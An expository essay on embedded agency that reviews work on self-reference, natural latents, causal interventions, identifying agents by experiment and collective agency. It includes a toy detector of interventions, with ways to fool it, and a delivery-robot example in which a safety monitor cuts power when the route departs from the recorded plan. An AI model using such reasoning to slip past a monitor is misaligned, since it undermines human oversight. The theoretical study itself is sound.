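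For example, suppose an observer measures a ball's position with a pointer that starts at zero but has an unknown momentum. The pointer moves by an amount that shows where the ball is, and the ball gets a kick that depends on the pointer's momentum. If the observer can read the pointer's whole state afterwards, it knows how big the kick was. It can then measure the ball's momentum with a second pointer, correct for the kick, and work out the ball's exact position and momentum before the measurements. But the second pointer has shifted the ball, so measuring the position again gives a different answer. If both pointers had started with zero momentum, neither would have disturbed the ball, and the limit would disappear.

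### Self-reference in the map and in the territory

Wentworth has argued that self-reference exists in maps but not in the territory. He sees the low-level universe as one big causal graph with no loops, and thinks self-reference appears only when someone discards information to get a description small enough to fit in a head.

Suppose a woman writes in her diary on Monday that her plans are always too ambitious. On Tuesday she reads this and plans less, and on Wednesday she writes that she has become too cautious. Each entry and each plan is a separate event that depends only on earlier ones. But if we sum this up as "her plans depend on what she thinks of her plans", we merge all the plans into one variable that depends on itself.

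Wentworth is right that the territory contains no paradox. When the woman at the corner predicts one turn and then makes the other, her prediction is false, but nothing strange has happened physically. A problem arises only if we require the prediction to match the turn. That requirement concerns how a map relates to its territory, so it is just as impossible to meet in a graph without loops. Wolpert's theorems support this, because he points out that they hold even though his devices cannot refer to themselves. So Wentworth's argument explains why a world containing such agents is consistent, but it doesn't show that the agents can have accurate maps of themselves.

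His idea of storing a pointer to the map instead of a copy handles the problem of size better. An exact copy of a million-byte map would need another million bytes, while a pointer on an ordinary computer takes eight. He compares the idea to a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The agent would follow the pointer only as far as a question required.

This makes some questions about oneself easy. To find out what it believes about the road to the airport, the agent looks up the road in its map. But the pointer leads only to the map, so the agent still needs a summary of the machinery that reads it. Other questions still take a long time to answer. An agent may have to think for an hour to find out what it will conclude after an hour's thought. For the woman at the corner, the process never ends, because her action depends on her prediction, which depends on her action.

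Wentworth recognized this difficulty and said the interesting question was which queries such a model can answer and how fast. He expected that it could efficiently answer a whole class of questions about the best choice, but he didn't know how to design an algorithm that would be correct and always finish. He also didn't want to treat the agent as a black box. If he saw a scan of his own brain, he would want his self-model to be able to learn from it. Learning from the scan would be the kind of outside correction that Fields and colleagues think self-models need.

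### Mirrors that reflect themselves

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, ran into the same regress while describing an ideal agent as a causal mirror. When such an agent observes something, it works backward from effects to causes. For example, it might work back from the light reaching its eyes to a news article, then to the journalist who wrote it and the events it describes. When the agent plans, it works backward from the outcome it wants to what would cause it, until it reaches its own actions.

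A perfect mirror of this kind would have to be at least as big as the universe, and it would have to reflect itself and any other agents reflecting it. Ruthenis answers that real agents are only approximate mirrors, and he thinks the theory of natural abstraction will explain how the approximation works. If his picture is right, abstraction is the last major missing piece in the theory of agents. He is unsure whether the picture is a real insight or just a helpful way of thinking.

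A commenter was reminded of an image of the universe as an array of mirrored balls, each reflecting all the others and the reflections inside them. With real balls, this regress ends quickly. If they are 10 centimeters wide and half a meter apart, each reflection is about a twentieth as wide as the thing it reflects. The reflection of a ball is 5 millimeters wide, the reflection of that reflection is a quarter of a millimeter wide, and the fourth reflection in the series is about as small as a wavelength of light.

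Compression can make a self-model fit in the same way. Suppose an agent devotes a tenth of its map to a model of itself, which devotes a tenth of its space to a model of that model, and so on. All the levels together take up only a tenth of the map.

Compression doesn't always make the predictions accurate. An agent can stop after a few levels if each one changes the answer less than the one before, as happens with drivers who respond gradually to a traffic forecast. For the woman at the corner, every extra level reverses the answer, so four levels are no better than one. Ruthenis's conclusion therefore depends on whether extra levels change the answer less and less for most of the facts that agents need to know about themselves.

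### A natural latent for oneself

An agent's model of itself should keep the information the agent is most likely to use, rather than shrink everything equally as a mirrored ball's reflection does. Natural latents suggest what that information might be if the observables are the agent's own actions.

Suppose a woman is late for work by ten minutes on average, and her lateness varies randomly by about five minutes from day to day. A hundred mornings are enough to estimate the average to within about half a minute. Let X₁ be her arrival times in spring and X₂ her arrival times in autumn. Either one reveals her habit, and if nothing else links the two seasons, her habit is an approximate natural latent, like the loading of a die. (If she reads her average and buys a louder alarm clock, it may stop being one, since a forecast can change its subject.)

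An agent's height, skills and lasting goals could also pass this test, because they all show up in many things she does. A plan might pass once she has written it down and told her friends about it. The exact state of her neurons would not pass, and neither would an idea she hasn't yet mentioned or acted on, because each exists in only one place. So a self-model made of natural latents would be small, but it would leave out most of the agent's current thinking, which she may need to know about while she is still making up her mind.

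The result also depends on which observables we choose. Fields and colleagues cite psychology experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people's explanations of their own behavior depended more on shared theories about why people do things than on the actual causes. If X₁ is what a woman says about her reasons and X₂ is what she does, the two may have little in common, so there may be no useful natural latent over them. She might learn more by comparing many of her actions, but other people could do that just as well.

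An agent's working summary of itself may also differ from the summary an outsider would make. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes the variables a system generates and uses in its own operation from those an observer uses to describe it. For example, the bacterium E. coli turns down its respiration genes when its surroundings get warmer, because warmth usually means oxygen will soon run out. One signal inside the bacterium stands for both temperature and oxygen, which a biologist would record separately.

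The chemistry inside a bacterium and a biologist's measurements of its surroundings are different observables, so the translation theorem doesn't imply that the two summaries will match.

### Concepts that depend on having a certain kind of mind

The commenter on the 2025 plan who doubted that an AI would find love and humor natural also thought that the way people's values would change as they grew wiser depends on how human minds are built. On this view, an AI with a different design would need an indirect description of those values, and the commenter doubted that it would form one unless someone taught it.

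Self-pointers help explain why a concept like humor might depend on the mind that uses it. A woman can decide whether a joke is funny by listening to it and noticing whether she laughs. Her concept of "funny" may be little more than a pointer to her own reactions, which her brain produces without her having to model them. An agent with a different kind of mind can't use this shortcut and has to model her reactions explicitly, much as we do when we guess which smells will interest a dog.

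The amount of information needed to replace the pointer varies a lot. "Within arm's reach" also refers to the speaker's own body, but another agent needs only one extra number to understand it, the length of the speaker's arm. Describing someone's sense of humor might take millions of numbers. So a concept like "funny" can have a short description for one kind of mind and a long one for another, even if both apply it to the same jokes.

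Other minds may still be able to learn the concept. Laughter leaves evidence in recordings, reviews and the jokes people repeat. If separate samples of this evidence agree on what people find funny, the human sense of humor is an approximate natural latent over them, and an AI could learn it as an outside observer.

The commenter's point about values is harder to answer. Nobody has yet done the centuries of reflection that might change what people want, so the AI can't observe the result and would have to predict it from a model of how people think.

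Another commenter replied that sharing our design would make a system more likely to have human concepts, but would not make it easier to point at those concepts inside the system. The commenter thought that being able to point at them was necessary for a good outcome.

Someone else in the discussion objected that minds keep developing, including the structures that produce their concepts. A pointer to one's own reactions keeps up with such changes automatically. A woman who calls a joke funny at forty uses the same pointer she used at ten, but it no longer picks out the same jokes. A full description of her sense of humor at ten would still pick out the old ones.

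## How an agent's own choices appear in a causal model of the world

A woman knows from her own laughter that a joke is funny, but to decide whether to tell it at a funeral, she has to work out how the mourners would react, even if she ends up keeping quiet. Every choice raises questions like this about how things would go if the chooser acted differently.

Someone outside a causal graph can work out what an action would lead to by setting the action by hand, which erases the arrows pointing into it. If a woman deciding whether to speak up is in her own graph, those arrows represent her reasons for keeping quiet. When she sets her action to speaking, the graph contains an action with no cause alongside the reasoning that would have led her to keep quiet.

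### What the map has to mark

Wentworth wanted maps to be causal so that agents could ask such questions. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, he accepted that the map might not show a hard boundary around the agent, but said it must at least mark the parts of the world that the agent's computation or actions will change. He also said the agent must be able to recognize copies of itself.

Copies of an agent's decision program matter even in simple cases. Suppose a robot cleaner runs a program to pick which room to clean first, and the manufacturer's server runs the same program on the same data so that it can turn on the lights in that room. The program picks the kitchen, and the robot uses its causal model to work out what would happen if it started in the hall. If it changes only its own movement in the model, the server still picks the kitchen, and the robot wrongly concludes that it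 would be cleaning the hall in the dark. If the program had picked the hall, the server would have picked it too, so the robot should have changed the program's output everywhere the program runs.

Natural abstraction theory can pick out this variable, the program's output, as a natural latent over the two machines' choices, because either choice reveals it and the choices are independent once we know it. But the robot can't learn from the theory that it controls this latent. An engineer watching both machines would find the same latent and see it as just a fact about them.

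Garrabrant described a similar problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). He said his main issue with causal graphs was that they don't work well with abstraction. For example, when one agent simulates another, we want to put several copies of the same structure in the graph.

### A node that detects interventions

Setting a variable by hand can leave traces elsewhere in the graph. Wentworth raised this possibility in *Examples of Causal Abstraction* and later gave a simple model of it. In that model, a hidden variable X has several noisy measurements, Y₁ to Yₙ, and another node turns on if any measurement is far from the rest.

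Suppose ten thermometers hang in a room at 20°C, each with a typical error of a tenth of a degree. A detector lights up if any reading is more than one degree from the median. This almost never happens normally, since it would take an error about ten times the usual size. But if someone sets the third thermometer to 25°C, the detector lights up. It has detected, from the ten readings alone, that the causal arrow from the room to that thermometer is missing.

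The detector is easy to fool. It detects nothing if someone sets one thermometer to 20.5, or all ten to 25. If someone sets six of them to 25, the median moves to 25 and the four accurate readings become the outliers. Wentworth also pointed out that the detector depends on knowing the original graph correctly. If the thermometers hung in different rooms, disagreement between them would be normal.

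He left the parallels to decision theory as an exercise for the reader. One parallel involves a delivery robot that records its plan before it sets off, with a safety monitor that cuts the power if the robot's route doesn't match the plan. The river road earns 10 points, the hill road earns 15, and a power cut loses 20. The robot plans to take the river road, then evaluates the hill road by changing only the route in its causal model. In the model, the recorded plan is still the river road, so the monitor cuts the power and the hill road scores 15 − 20 = −5. The robot therefore stays with the river road. But if it had actually decided on the hill road, it would have recorded that plan and earned 15.

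A robot that initially planned to take the hill road would reject the river road for the same reason, much as an agent that always turns left judges the right-hand path by what would happen if a cosmic ray scrambled its circuits.

The robot could intervene on its plan instead of its route. But the same problem comes up one step earlier if a technician has read the robot's code, predicted its plan and written the prediction in a logbook that the monitor checks. If the robot keeps moving the intervention back, it ends up intervening on things like its own design, which it can't change.

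When an agent considers another action, it should hold fixed the traces of its past but not the traces of the decision it is making now. For example, a man who never dances might imagine that if he danced tonight, his friends would ask whether he was ill. He is probably right, because their expectations come from years of parties that tonight's decision can't change. An ordinary causal graph doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of trace.

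### Agents that calculate with a model

In January 2020, Wentworth published several posts about agents inside causal models. *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (2020) begins with notation. The probability of X given Y always depends on some model M, so he writes it as P[X | Y, M]. Setting a variable by hand is then an operation that takes in one model and returns another:

M′ = do(Z = 1, M)

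In the new model, Z has no incoming arrows and always equals 1. This change turns the model into an object that something else can use as an input, and Wentworth thinks this is what agents do. He expected some readers to find the change trivial.

An agent has a model, A → B, that predicts the result B of each action A. It uses this model to choose an action, so the agent as a whole has the form (A → B) → A. Garrabrant called this the "type of agency" in *(A → B) → A*. Wentworth later drew such agents with a cloud around the part of the graph that the agent models and an arrow from the cloud to the action. The arrows form no loop because the action depends on a model of later events, not on the events themselves.

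His example is an investor who can invest any amount from nothing to one dollar. Suppose the payout in dollars is 1.6 times the square root of the investment. The best choice is 64 cents, which pays $1.28 for a profit of 64 cents. Someone who only sees her invest 64 cents can't tell whether she worked this out or always invests that amount.

The difference appears if someone fixes the payout at one dollar, regardless of the amount invested. A person who always invests 64 cents then makes 36 cents, while the investor who calculates invests nothing and makes a dollar.

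In an ordinary causal graph, setting a variable by hand never changes its causes. When someone lit kerosene in the gas grill, for example, the knob stayed on high. That rule fails here, because fixing the payout changes the investment that comes before it. The change affects her choice through her model, so she has to learn of it before she invests.

A commenter asked why Wentworth didn't distinguish between the actual model and the agent's beliefs about it. He answered that the most interesting case is when the two coincide, as game theorists usually assume. If they don't, he counts the mismatch as a failure of the high-level description. This is reasonable for an outsider deciding when the word "agent" applies. But an embedded agent needs a way to get a model that matches a world containing it, and the construction assumes this match.

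Choosing an action also discards much of the information in the model. A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that with three actions and two possible results, there are 2³ = 8 possible models but only three possible choices, so an agent must make the same choice under some different models.

In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020), Wentworth then considered how to build agents out of parts that are not agents. Adding more arrows to an ordinary graph never produces a cloud, he noted, but an ordinary graph might behave as if it had one at a higher level of description. His only example was the detector, which is made of ordinary parts but acts like a node that inspects the model and lights up if arrows are missing. It isn't a full agent, because it doesn't affect anything inside the cloud. He wanted a theory of which ordinary models can be summarized as models with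 agents, and which questions could be answered correctly from the summaries.

### Identifying agents by experiment

We can recognize Wentworth's investor as an agent because she changes her behavior when the payout rule changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

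In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

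For each ordinary variable, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable that describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the mouse example, the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the odds of finding cheese on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule responds. If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that knows this will choose left. It will also choose left if, instead, the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time.

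The experiments also show that the mouse's goal is to get the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, because the ice mattered to it only as a factor in getting the cheese. But it responds to the cheese even if getting it has no further effect.

The mouse must be able to learn about the change before it settles on a decision rule. If the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse goes right as usual. Kenton and colleagues call a change the mouse can learn about beforehand a pre-policy intervention, and one made without warning a post-policy intervention. The delivery robot confused the two, because it changed its route as if it had already settled on a plan when it should have been choosing one.

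Some familiar devices, such as thermostats, fail the test. A thermostat would not change its behavior if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, a trained AI system usually counts as an agent only together with its training process, because only that process adapts.

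*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent only in the version that has them. In a summary of their work, also called *Discovering Agents*, they accept the related point that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeler chose.

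A commenter on the summary objected that agents that can reflect can change their policy after a single event, so the line between a policy and a one-off decision isn't sharp. The commenter also wanted to treat the mechanisms of the ice and the cheese as beliefs in the mouse's brain, with arrows running from what it sees to what it believes. The graph would then show the mouse's own model of the world, whereas in the original version the mechanisms are facts about the world that an experimenter can change.

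### Recovering a model from competent choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that make nearly the best possible decision after any of a large set of changes to their environment, provided they know what has changed. They proved that for almost all environments, such an agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of the variables that matter to its goal. If the decisions are always optimal, the graph is exact.

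The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a man scores a point if he takes an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, so he takes it whenever he thinks rain is more likely than not. To find out what chance of rain he has in mind, we tell him that a machine will make it rain with probability r and otherwise leave the weather alone, and we vary r. If he thinks the natural chance is 30%, he will switch to taking the umbrella when r + (1 − r) × 0.3 reaches 0.5, which is at r = 2/7. So if he switches there, we can infer that he had 30% in mind. We can test his beliefs about causes in the same way. If he understands barometers, telling him that we lowered the mercury in one with a pump won't change his mind about the rain.

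Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the score, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. This rules out Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. It also rules out traffic maps that redirect drivers. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

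In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the agent does change its environment. The environment is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. If it is competent at goals with up to n sub-goals, someone who knows its policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

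√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all pushes. If the agent never does worse than the best possible agent (δ = 0) on goals with 51 sub-goals, the error in our estimate of the door's probability of opening is at most 0.1. With 201 sub-goals, it is at most 0.05.

We get these estimates by offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. In the door example, one goal is to open the door on more than 40 of its next 100 pushes, and the other is to open it on 40 or fewer. The choice shows which goal the agent considers more likely to succeed, and repeating this with other cutoffs narrows down the agent's estimate. This takes many choices because, as the counting argument shows, each one contains very little information about the agent's model.

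Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals of every length and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

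The 2025 result covers influence and part of the demand about the agent's own choices. The recovered model includes the effects of every available action, even those the agent won't take. But the result's starting assumptions leave out much of what makes an agent embedded. They treat the environment as a function from actions to probabilities, which Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent doesn't have. The state could include a robot's arm and battery, but the rule that chooses the robot's actions is separate from the state. The agent also sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, so none of its actions can permanently damage it.

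Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses its model, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows. They know the information is in the policy because they can extract it, but the agent might not be able to extract it.

### Treating a group as one agent

Some systems adapt even though none of their parts pursues the overall goal. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic is trained only to be accurate, and the actor is trained only to get a high rating. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 3 and 7. The critic learns these rewards and the actor takes the second action. If the first reward rises to 9, the critic updates its prediction and the actor switches, so the whole system behaves as if it were trying to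 maximize the reward.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain why this description is correct. They start with a detailed model that separates the actor from the critic, and a simple model with one agent that maximizes the reward. They prove that the simple model is interventionally consistent for a specified set of changes, as the thermostat model is for changes to the dial. This partly answers Wentworth's question about which causal models can be summarized as models with agents, although their detailed model already contains agents.

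The definition of an agent also requires that its behavior change in some circumstances. Without this requirement, a system with no preferences would count as an agent, since any behavior is equally good for it. Under this definition, a group provably can't be an agent if the rules governing its parts never respond to changes elsewhere and the summary of the group keeps all the information that feeds into its decision. For example, describing a pile of rocks as a single object doesn't make it an agent.

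The condition about information matters because a summary can make a fixed rule seem to adapt. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever a sensor at the front door goes off, there is another sensor at the back door, and someone records only how many sensors go off. If visitors use the two doors equally often, the lamp lights up half the time when one sensor goes off. If 90% of visitors start using the front door, it lights up 90% of the time. The lamp's rule appears to have changed, although the wiring is the same. (To count as an agent, the lamp would also have to change in ways that served some goal.) Wentworth's detector is similar, since it seems to inspect the model only if we leave out the readings it compares.

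Jørgensen and colleagues tried their framework on a simulation of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country will pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model that treats each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels better than a baseline that always predicts no change. When each country adopted its citizens' median preference, the model's average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for the baseline. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, in which voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others, the errors were 0.062 for the model and 1.254 for the baseline. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 compared with 4.645.

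On this view, whether a country is an agent depends on how well describing it as one predicts what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a behavioral or "black-box" approach. The country doesn't need a concept of itself, and neither do its citizens.

### Applying the tests to oneself

All these results describe agents from the outside. An experimenter moves the cheese, an algorithm queries the policy, and a modeler compares the simple model with the detailed one. But an agent might be able to apply the same tests to its own map of the world.

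A mouse with an accurate causal model of its world could look for itself by searching the model for things that would adapt if their actions had different effects. It would find itself, the cat and the other mice, but the test wouldn't show the mouse which one it was. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem because it knows its own source code and looks for where that code is running. The mouse would also have to predict whether it would go left if the cheese were on the left. It can do this by imagining the situation and making the decision, which takes about as much effort as a real choice. This fails only when the decision depends on the prediction, as it does for a woman who always turns the opposite way from the one she predicts.

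Mechanism variables would help the delivery robot. If it intervenes on its decision rule, its recorded plan and its route both follow from the new rule, so the monitor leaves the power on. Mechanism variables help the robot cleaner less. Kenton and colleagues give each variable its own mechanism, so the cleaner and the server would have separate decision rules even though they run the same program.

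The cleaner could instead use the approach of Jørgensen and colleagues and treat the two machines as one agent that makes one decision. This model correctly predicts that the lights would be on in the hall. Its predictions would be wrong if someone changed the data on the server alone, so the cleaner needs to know which changes the model covers. An engineer can find out by comparing it with a detailed model of both machines. To do the same, the cleaner would need a detailed model of itself, but it has no room for one, which is why it relies on summaries.
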